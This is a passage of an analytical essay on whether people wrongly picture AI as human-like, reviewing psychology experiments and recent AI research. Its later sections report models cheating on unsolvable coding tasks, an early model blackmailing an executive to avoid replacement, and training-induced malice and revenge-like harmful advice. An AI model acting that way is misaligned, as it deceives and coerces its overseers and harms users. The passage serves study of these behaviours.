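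Films and novels could also explain the bias. Someone who has watched a dozen films about resentful robots may expect an AI to be resentful because she learned to from the films, rather than because her mind falls back on a human model. Yudkowsky would still be right that she is biased, but better stories might then be enough to correct the bias.

Barrett and Keil left open whether people use a human model for anything that has intentions, or only for agents they barely understand. Both possibilities lead to the same prediction for the chapter's first readers, who had no experience of a machine like Uncomp, but to different predictions once people use AI every day. If the bias depends on poor understanding, it should shrink as people learn how the machines behave.

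### From human limits to human motives

Barrett and Keil tested only whether people imagine God's abilities as limited in human ways. The danger Yudkowsky describes comes mainly from an AI's goals, and from builders who wrongly assume that the AI will be friendly.

The gap is easiest to see in the monster on the magazine cover, which Yudkowsky discusses soon after the experiments as though it were another example of the same thing. Suppose an experimenter had given the artist Barrett and Keil's test with the monster in place of God. The items would have been about whether the monster had to stop one task to begin another, or whether a spaceship's engines kept it from hearing the woman scream. The artist could have answered every item correctly and still drawn a giant insect that desires a human woman.

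The cover is weak evidence for a different reason. It seems to show a human motive, but nobody asked the artist what giant insects want, so there is no stated belief to compare with the picture. The artist may not even have meant the monster to desire the woman, and might have chosen an attractive victim to help sell the magazine to human readers. Yudkowsky needs a case in which someone denies that a machine has a certain human motive and then relies on its having that motive, and neither the students nor the artist provides one.

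He could reply that if people humanize even God's location, while expressly denying that it is like a human's, they will surely humanize God's motives. Barrett and Keil begin their article with earlier research on the personality people give to God. In one study, people with higher self-esteem tended to have a more loving image of God, and other researchers linked loneliness to the idea of a wrathful God. Barrett and Keil thought readers would easily accept this sort of anthropomorphism, and suspected that anthropomorphism went much further.

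Many religions teach that God is loving or angry. A lonely man who imagines a wrathful God may well be projecting, but he isn't contradicting his professed beliefs. Research on such projection therefore can't show that people keep projecting a motive onto God after they have rejected the idea that God has it.

Dacey describes a 1944 experiment that comes closer. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short cartoon of moving shapes, and the viewers attributed intentional actions to them. Presumably few viewers would have said, if asked, that a triangle has intentions. But "it's chasing the other one" is also a convenient way to describe how a shape moves, and a viewer can say it without expecting the shape to do anything a shape would not do.

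Whether people who put limits on an imagined being also give it human motives depends on why they add the limits. Barrett and Keil consider the psychologist Thomas Ward's theory of "structured imagination", in which people imagine an unfamiliar being by borrowing from familiar ones of the same general kind. Someone who starts from a human would probably borrow human motives along with human senses. But Barrett and Keil also suggest that people rely on their intuitions about physical objects. A student who puts God in one place because objects are always in one place has no reason to make God jealous as well. The experiments don't show which of these happened.

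Human limits do matter for another part of Yudkowsky's case. Later in the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) complains that even the phrase "artificial superintelligence" may bring to mind "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine that is brilliant at chess or mathematics but has no superhuman skill at persuading people or planning far ahead. Picturing an AI as a single mind doing one job at a time is a similar mistake, since many copies of a program can run at once. If the effect carries over to machines, the experiments are better evidence that people will underestimate what AI can do than that they will misjudge its goals.

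### From quick answers to careful forecasts

The students in Study 1 had about two seconds for each item, whereas someone forecasting the effects of AI can spend months on the question and show the result to critics.

Extra time probably reduces anthropomorphic errors but doesn't eliminate them. Students with printed stories and no time limit still made many errors about God, and only the super-agents group nearly avoided them. Barrett and Keil concluded that it is "very difficult" to avoid anthropomorphizing nonnatural agents, though possible in some contexts. They also cautioned that Study 2 was a slow reading task, so it gives no reason to think that training would make avoiding it easy in real time.

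Dacey faced the same problem, because he wanted to draw conclusions about scientists who study animals, and they don't make snap judgements about stories. Unlike Yudkowsky, he cited evidence about experts. In the research he reviews, unconscious social biases affect medical decisions, court proceedings and hiring, including hiring by scientists, and people who see themselves as objective show more of this bias. Dacey concludes that expertise and careful thought are not enough to stop a cognitive bias. He adds that anthropomorphism can enter at every stage of research, from designing an experiment to choosing between theories, and that an error at one stage can make the next error worse.

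This makes it plausible, but only by analogy, that the human-like picture of AI survives careful reasoning. An employer can act on a stereotype without stating it, whereas a forecaster who writes that an AI will want revenge has stated the assumption, so other people can criticize it. The assumptions most likely to survive criticism are those the critics share, and Yudkowsky argues that people have the most trouble noticing what all humans have in common.

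Forecasters in 2008 also lacked a sheet listing the right properties, which is probably what had helped the super-agents group most. Nobody could write such a sheet for a superintelligent machine, so forecasters had few facts to check their predictions against.

### From a human-like picture to a mistake

Barrett and Keil's method detects a conflict between two of a person's ideas. At least one must be wrong, but the method can't show which. With Uncomp it's easy to tell, because the experimenters invented the machine and its properties. With a real AI, the professed concept might be the mistaken one. An engineer might say that her system is nothing like a human and still expect it to flatter her. If it does, her working concept was more accurate on that point than the one she professed.

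Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that human-like expectations fail, and he bases it on the enormous range of possible minds. He writes in the draft that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia". But we can infer little from this about the designs that people will actually build, because they won't be a random sample from that range.

He could make a weaker claim, that human-like expectations are unreliable whether or not they are false. That would be enough to justify telling people to stop consulting their own feelings, but it would not justify assuming that AI will lack whatever trait a human would have.

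Researchers who study animals have long argued about this second mistake. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call wrongly denying human-like traits to animals "anthropectomy", from the Greek for cutting out the human. Psychologists generally prefer missing a real effect to reporting a false one, but Andrews and Huss argue that this preference can't justify treating anthropomorphism as worse than anthropectomy. Dacey makes a similar objection to Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should explain an animal's behaviour by the simplest psychological process that predicts it. The rule is meant to correct a bias towards overestimating intelligence, but researchers sometimes apply it when nobody has made that error. Someone who removes every human-like trait from her picture of AI likewise risks removing some that were accurate.

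### Disbelief as protection

Yudkowsky has a good answer to much of this. He was warning his readers, and a warning needs less support than a prediction. A reader may think she won't imagine an AI as a person because she knows it isn't one. To answer her, Yudkowsky only has to show that sincere disbelief can fail to prevent this kind of mistake, and an example about God is enough. He doesn't have to show which human traits she will project onto an AI, or that everyone projects them.

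On this reading, the chapter leaves out the result that would have supported it most. In Study 2, Barrett and Keil told one group to think of God as "radically different from a human". That instruction is almost exactly what the imagined reader tells herself about AI, and it did not help. The groups were small, and the published figures are compatible with a true benefit of up to about ten percentage points, but even that would be only a third of the gap between the plain God group and the super-agents group.

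Being told something is not the same as sincerely believing it, and someone who has thought for years about how machines differ from people might do better than a student who has just read one sentence. But most of the students in Study 1 made the errors too, and they had described their own views of God in some detail.

The answer works against a general denial that AI is human-like, but much less well against specific knowledge of how it differs. Students who had read that Mog can pay attention to any number of things at once rarely assumed that Mog was distracted. So the warning applies best to a reader who says only that AI is nothing like a human. A reader who has worked out that a particular system can run in many places at once, and has thought about what follows, is probably less prone to that particular error. None of these experiments tested whether a similar list of denials would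 stop people from assuming human motives.

### A charge that both sides make

Even if people project human motives onto machines, they could project kindness as easily as cruelty. In *Satori Before Singularity*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2012) cites the 2008 chapter when he describes two familiar figures from books, films and games: a benevolent AI that acts in humanity's best interests, and a psychopathic AI that sees humans as inferiors and as competitors for resources. He calls both "anthropocentric stereotypes" that draw on the values of modern Western society. He proposes instead a mind that makes no deep division between itself and the world, though he too draws on human ideas to explain it, those of Wittgenstein and Zen Buddhism.

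The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) writes in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection gave some humans a desire to dominate, he says, but a machine need not acquire one. He finds it telling that so many people who predict disaster never imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to kill innocent people or rule the world. The jibe is effective, but an AI imagined this way is still modelled on humans.

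Other writers have made similar charges. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun suggest that we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepts that AI carries ordinary engineering risks, such as a faulty update that disables a fleet of cars, but attributes the "special" fears of AI to excessive anthropomorphism. The Los Angeles Times op-ed *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) argues that a thinking machine unsettles people because it mixes mind with matter, and that they mistake their own fear for a threat from the machine. On that account, people project an emotional reaction and don't need to use themselves as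 a model.

Despite these charges, Pinker and Yudkowsky both think that a machine does not acquire human goals just by being intelligent. They disagree about whether it would need human-like ambition to be dangerous. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, readers complain that Pinker has argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would have some of the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If this idea is right, a machine could try to take control without wanting power for its own sake, because control would help it achieve almost any other goal.

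Pinker also rejects the fear that a machine could do great harm by accident, by pursuing a badly chosen goal too literally. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls such scenarios self-refuting. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but misunderstands what people meant. Yudkowsky could reply that Pinker is now the one projecting. A clever and decent person who understood what we meant would usually do it, but by Pinker's own distinction, being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a machine might understand our wishes perfectly without wanting to fulfil them.

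In the same essay, Pinker mocks the idea of an AI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". He thinks that people who fear AI imagine it with too few limits, whereas the students in the experiments imagined God with too many. A writer can therefore attribute almost any picture of AI to psychological bias, whether the AI is kind, cruel, weak or all-powerful.

These accusations explain why someone might hold a belief, but a belief with a bad origin can still be true. In his own warning about rationalization, Yudkowsky writes that if a belief began as a projection, finding a neutral-seeming argument for it later does not change what caused it. That argument could still be sound. If the argument for instrumental convergence is sound, it supports the fear of AI even for someone who first became afraid while watching a film. Yudkowsky's warning is still a reason to check such an argument with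 extra care.

The charge is easier to test when it concerns particular methods, because other scientists can check whether a study has those faults and run a better one. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They write that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge people who study scheming to avoid these faults, and suggest ways to make the research more rigorous.

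Barrett and Keil's results show that many people who could say how an agent differed from a human failed to use that knowledge when following a story about it. The most we can conclude about AI is that a person's sincere statement that it is nothing like a human is poor evidence that her predictions are free of human assumptions. This applies equally to people who expect a kind machine and people who expect a cruel one. Both need evidence about machines to show that their predictions are right, because these results don't help us decide what an AI will want.

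## Do people expect real AI systems to behave like humans?

Barrett and Keil asked students to imagine a fictional computer, so nobody could check the students' expectations against a real machine. Researchers can now ask people to predict what existing AI systems will do and compare the predictions with the systems' actual behavior. Some of these experiments concern generosity and cooperation, which are much closer to motives than anything the God experiments measured.

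### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford began to study whether people treat computers as social beings. In an experiment published in 1994, students worked with a computer that gave them 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on that same machine, and others on an identical one in the next room.

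People usually give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about herself than to someone else who asks about her. The students did the same with a computer. Their average rating of it was 5.6 when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on another one. The program had no face or voice, and referred to itself as "this computer" rather than "I".

Nass and Moon reviewed this work in 2000 and rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. Nass's group used that word for a conscious belief that a machine has human features, and their participants knew that computers don't warrant human treatment. The group thought participants were reacting automatically to social cues, because human brains evolved when only living creatures gave such cues. Yudkowsky's argument in the 2008 chapter starts from a similar evolutionary premise.

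The 1994 result has not held up well. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* ("CASA" stands for "Computers Are Social Actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. The original experiment had only about ten students in each group, but it found a difference of about one and a half standard deviations. A study of 132 people would almost certainly have detected an effect that large.

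Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to desktop computers while any social behaviour from a computer was a novelty, and later stopped. The original result might also have been due to chance in a small sample. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both machines. This would fit the ratings, since 5.7 is close to the polite group's rating in 1994, but comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is risky.

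Even a reliable politeness effect would be weak evidence about how people expect machines to behave, because someone can thank a chatbot out of habit and still know exactly what it will do. People also don't always treat machines as they treat each other. In *One size fits all?*, researchers adapted a test of consideration for other people to robots, and participants were less considerate towards the robots.

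### Are problems that are hard for humans hard for AI?

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more specific expectation. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult. But it failed around a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including some that almost every adult got right.

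Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to have answered particular questions correctly, and asked 222 others the same about a randomly chosen human. Participants tried each question themselves before predicting, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Neither group's instructions mentioned the other, so the task did not prompt people to compare humans with machines.

ChatGPT was about equally likely to answer a question correctly however hard the question was for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore counted it as an error if people expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that humans find harder. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and about a 65% chance for the hardest. For humans, their predictions fell from about 85% to 30%. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

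Predictions fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for humans. People may apply the human pattern only partly to a machine, or they may apply it fully to an agent they think is better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predictions about humans fell about as slowly as the predictions about ChatGPT. This would fit Heiphetz and colleagues' suggestion that people imagine God by starting from a human mind and adjusting upwards. However, selecting the most optimistic people would flatten the slope anyway, because predictions cannot exceed 100%.

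It is less clear that the participants reasoned badly. They had not seen ChatGPT's results, and a longer calculation gives any agent more chances to make a mistake. Their guess was sensible but wrong for this model on these questions, and Dreyfuss and Raux say they don't mean the result as a general claim about AI. The participants did predict a machine's performance from how hard the questions are for humans, as Yudkowsky would expect, but unlike the students in the God experiments, they had not first stated a different view.

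In another part of the experiment, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one question and then revised their prediction about another. Success on a hard question raised their confidence more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question lowered it more than failure on a hard one. ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard humans found the questions, so this was a poor way to judge it. It would be a good way to judge a pupil, since a child who can't add is unlikely to manage algebra.

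### Morgan and the black box

These expectations can affect how people use AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants two sets of problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. For each of 60 practice problems, participants chose a human or the AI and learned whether their choice had solved it. They then made the final choice of who should solve each kind of problem.

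Half of the participants were introduced to the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half read about a "black box". In the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group also chose the best policy more often (73% compared with 55%).

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a person ranks all agents on one scale of ability and all problems on one scale of difficulty. If she sees the AI beat humans on hard problems, she must conclude that it has more ability than they do and will beat them on easy problems too. This reasoning works much better for people than for a machine with a different pattern of strengths. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI's abilities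 to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

The finding about the best policy is less certain than the one about over-reliance. The figures come from 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description also reduced over-reliance but did not lead more people to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux believe that many people in that sample misjudged which problems humans found hard, so for the later sample they labelled the two problem sets "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered people's general opinion of the AI, which explains part of the drop in over-reliance but apparently not all of it.

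Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its mistakes. The answers were all equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get a humanlike mistake, such as advice on where to install one, or a stranger one, such as advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw humanlike mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. A person who made the baby food mistake would probably be a bad adviser, but parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

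### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalize across 79 kinds of task, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 of these judgements.

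For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change anyone's estimate for the second. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect estimates for an arithmetic question. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would lead people to revise their estimates. It did this fairly well, which means people generalize in consistent ways. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

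Vafa and colleagues counted it as an error when people's confidence did not match what a model could do. In one case, people saw that a model had solved a problem in economics and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. To compare models, the researchers scored each judgement as follows:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence that it is right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. When α is 1, confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones count equally toward a good score. A large α suits a task like medical advice, where trusting a wrong answer does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

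With equal weights, people's expectations matched GPT-4 better than any of the seven other models. GPT-4 came last when α was 99, and Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can create false confidence. This second ranking is weak evidence, because the eight scaled scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the confidence levels came from the researchers' program rather than from people who had watched GPT-4 at work.

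The main results also do not show that people based their expectations on how humans behave. Some participants explained their answers with ideas about computers. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another thought that the model had a database of questions with known answers. Others sounded more like they were judging a person, such as one who noted that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

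In a smaller study, Vafa and colleagues compared predictions about AI with predictions about humans, using only chemistry and logic questions. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate for people, so the way they generalized suited humans better than it suited these models. But the study can't show what participants would have expected if they had known they were judging an AI.

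### What would an AI choose?

The most relevant experiment for Yudkowsky's argument is about AI's choices rather than its abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) gave 300 Americans nine economic problems with real money at stake. Participants decided, for example, how much to give to a stranger, how much to bet and whether to cooperate with another player. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

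| Problem | Participants' own average | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

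In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. Because participants treated the AI as human-like, they expected it to cooperate about as often as they did, but it almost never did. In the giving problems, the same assumption led them to expect it to be much less generous than it was.

To measure how human-like the predictions were, He and colleagues used this formula:

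relative accuracy = 1 − |prediction − AI| ÷ (|prediction − AI| + |prediction − human|)

A score of 1 means the average prediction matched the AI's choice, and 0 means it matched the average human choice. In the first giving problem, the average prediction was 17.3 tokens from the AI's choice and 4.4 from the average human choice, for a score of 0.20. Scores across the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The formula ignores direction, so it makes predictions in the betting problem look slightly better than they were. People expected the AI to take more risk than they did, but it took much less.

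Participants also projected their personal preferences onto the AI. In the first giving problem, participants who gave ten tokens more than others predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more. To check that people weren't just repeating their earlier answers, He and colleagues also asked them to predict the AI's choice in a new giving problem. People who had been generous in the other giving problems expected the AI to be generous in this one. The amounts they had bet predicted their expectations much less well.

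These results are good evidence that people use themselves and other humans to predict what an AI will choose. It is harder to say whether this was unreasonable. The chatbot was choosing for a human user, so there was reason to expect a human-like choice. And a person who knows little about other people's preferences can sensibly treat her own as a clue. In a later experiment, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other humans' choices and found about as much projection. People seem to have treated the AI much as they would treat a stranger, though their predictions about humans were much more accurate.

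The study also comes close to comparing professed and working concepts. At the end, participants said how far they agreed that AI makes decisions similarly to humans. The researchers found little sign that projection varied with such attitudes, so people who doubted the similarity seem to have projected their own preferences about as much as people who accepted it. People who took longer over their predictions did not project significantly less. However, few participants held extreme views, and a sample of 300 may be too small to reveal a modest difference. The question about similarity was also very general, whereas Barrett and Keil asked students about the same limits they later tested.

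He and colleagues argue theoretically that an improvement in an AI can leave its user worse off. Someone who overestimates how closely an AI's choices match human ones will let it decide too often. If the AI then improves a little, she may start to rely on it for decisions that she would still have made better herself.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers note that newer ones may be closer to what people expect. The researchers expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right if each predicts that the same machine will choose as they would. The choices were also small and familiar, and predicting how a chatbot will divide some tokens is very different from predicting the goals of a future AI that acts on its own behalf.

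All three teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take studies for pay. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that Prolific users differ substantially from the American public in some of their attitudes to AI. This difference matters more for the size of the errors than for comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

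### What people say about chatbots' minds

Surveys with direct questions about AI minds seem to contradict each other. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites two recent surveys in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious. But *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), a research review, reports that people attribute very little sentience to current AI, usually less than to ants. Both findings can be true if most people give chatbots a score that is low but above zero. The questions also differ, since consciousness means having any experience at all, whereas sentience means having pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

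Surveys by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organization, found that between 2021 and 2023 Americans became more likely to see AIs as having minds of their own. People's answers also depend on how researchers introduce the subject. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing chatbots as companions changed which mental capacities people thought they had. Westh similarly argued that the wording of Barrett and Keil's stories affected people's answers.

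It is also unclear what people mean when they say that a chatbot is conscious. Peters lists ten attitudes that might explain the statement, several of which are not beliefs. A person may give the answer she thinks the researchers want, or say it to show support for an online community. A user may enjoy pretending that a companion chatbot has feelings, as a reader enjoys a fictional character. Someone may also treat chatbots as conscious as a precaution, without believing that they are.

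Conversely, in Peters's example, a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. Barrett and Keil looked for this kind of conflict in ideas of God. According to Peters, however, studies of AI consciousness have relied entirely on self-reports, so they have measured only professed concepts. A person who gives ChatGPT a very low score for sentience may still picture something human-like when she predicts what it will do.

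People expect AI to differ from humans in some ways. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) compared what people expect from a human and from an AI in response to the same query. For one set of queries that implicitly sought reassurance, expectations of esteem or emotional support were 94% for humans and 58% for AI. People also expected more information and practical help from AI than from humans. They therefore seem to think of AI partly as a human and partly as a stereotypical computer, helpful but unemotional.

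The stereotype of AI as a detached machine can also be wrong. The same study found that language models tended to assume users wanted validation, as people often do when talking with each other. A user who expects detachment may not notice that the model is flattering her.

### When is the tendency strong?

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphize. Two parts of it are relevant to prediction. People reason about unfamiliar agents from what they know about humans, especially themselves, because this knowledge comes to mind easily. They also want to make sense of things they don't understand, and thinking of those things as human is a quick way to do so. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) applies the theory to AI, whose workings are hidden from most users, and argues that experts face the same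 pressures as everyone else.

If the theory is right, the tendency should be stronger when a machine reminds people of humans. The experiment with Morgan and the black box supports this. Language may be an even stronger cue than a name or logo. *LLMorphism* (2026) cites Barrett and Keil's study as evidence that people humanize supernatural agents. It also points out that for most of history only humans produced fluent, meaningful language, so people may have learned to assume a mind is behind it. The finding that people use their own preferences to predict an AI's choices also fits the theory.

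The theory also implies that people should rely less on a human model as they learn more about a machine, but the evidence for this is mixed. He and colleagues found no sign that people with more experience of AI projected less or predicted better. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a third of the Morgan group still relied on the AI too much after 60 rounds of practice. But people can use a machine often without learning how it differs from a person. For example, someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every day may never find out how it would behave in a prisoner's dilemma.

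Heyselaar expects people to stop treating chatbots socially once the novelty wears off, as she thinks happened with desktop computers. If she is right, this should happen soon, because about half of American adults now use chatbots and about a quarter use them every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people still treat chatbots socially, partly because chatbots are new and partly because they give more advanced social cues than desktop computers could. The novelty will fade with use, but the social cues will remain as long as chatbots talk like people.

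## Is it an error to expect today's AI to resemble humans?

People who expected GPT-4o to share money and cooperate much as they would were wrong. Whether this habit is a bias depends on how often it misleads, which depends on the machine. The 2008 chapter argued that expecting AI to resemble humans is no guide to what it will do, because humans fill only a tiny part of the range of possible minds. Since then, companies have trained their best-known AI systems on human writing, so these systems are far from a random sample of that range.

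### Why the question changed

Developers make a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to predict what ambitious or jealous people do. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its replies fit one character, a helpful and honest assistant.

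Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their paper *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story. It makes sense to ask what a character wants or believes, even if it makes little sense to ask this about the network that produces the character's lines.

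### Predicting what a model will learn

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from how training changes models. Researchers trained models to write insecure computer code in response to ordinary requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the code contained no mention of such desires. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

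In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In another experiment, researchers trained a different model on stories in which the characters' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never said so. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

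Human psychology predicted GPT-4.1's behavior less well before this training. The model gave harmful advice to rude users in only 0.3% of conversations, so anyone who expected it to take revenge for an insult would nearly always have been wrong. *Story Imprinting* also notes a possible conflict with the persona theory, presumably because a story about someone else is not obviously evidence about the assistant.

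Models also learn from stories about machines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about a secret goal it must not reveal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, and suggest that the model was drawing on the AIs described in its training data. People who expect sinister machines because of fiction may sometimes be right, because models are trained on the same fiction.

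The persona theory is hard to refute. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry", mistakes few educated people would make. Marks and colleagues reply that such mistakes may show only the limits of the underlying model, just as an author can fail to write a clever character well. That may be true, but a user who relies on the answer will still be wrong.

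### Desperation inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they asked the model to write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of activity for each. These patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous, although only the number in the message had changed.

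The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns. In one test, they gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they boosted it.

In another test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of scenarios like this. Boosting "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and suppressing it lowered the rate to zero. The version Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

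Most people know that desperation can make a person cut corners, which would have helped them predict the results. But they could easily have missed the desperation itself, because when the researchers boosted "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting mood in the model's activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of characters in a story the model is writing, though the model can draw on earlier text. The researchers stress that the mechanism may be very different from human emotion and that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

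### Neither a person nor a mere machine

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essay in its online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, warns against both treating AI as human and treating it as a "mere machine", and calls the second mistake "mechanomorphism". *LLMorphism* traces the word to 1948, when it meant explaining human behaviour in terms of machines.

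Yudkowsky and Soares reject both kinds of reasoning, even when it would support their case. One person might predict that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent working without pay, which assumes that AIs have human emotions. Another might predict that an AI will carry out its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. This assumes that a machine must be unreflective. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it won't care.

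Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of the second mistake is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that a machine would never beat him. In a 1996 match, IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of possible positions, with no intuition about pawns or desire to win, and some of the moves it found looked inspired. They suggest that Kasparov expected a machine to play like a human without the creativity, so he also made the mistake of using human thinking as the model.

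The essay keeps the 2008 chapter's example of the monster on the magazine cover but does not mention the God experiments, so it offers no experimental evidence that people anthropomorphize against their own stated beliefs. Kasparov is a better example than the cover artist in one way, because he publicly stated an expectation that turned out to be wrong. But he is only one person, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the account of his reasoning is partly a guess.

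Marks and colleagues suggest that an assistant might sabotage its developer out of revenge if it believes people have mistreated it. They argue that a model trained on human writing may predict that a mistreated character would be resentful. This part of the persona theory need not conflict with the essay, because Yudkowsky and Soares object only to assuming human emotions "without further argument". Marks and colleagues have not seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

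### The same verdict for different reasons

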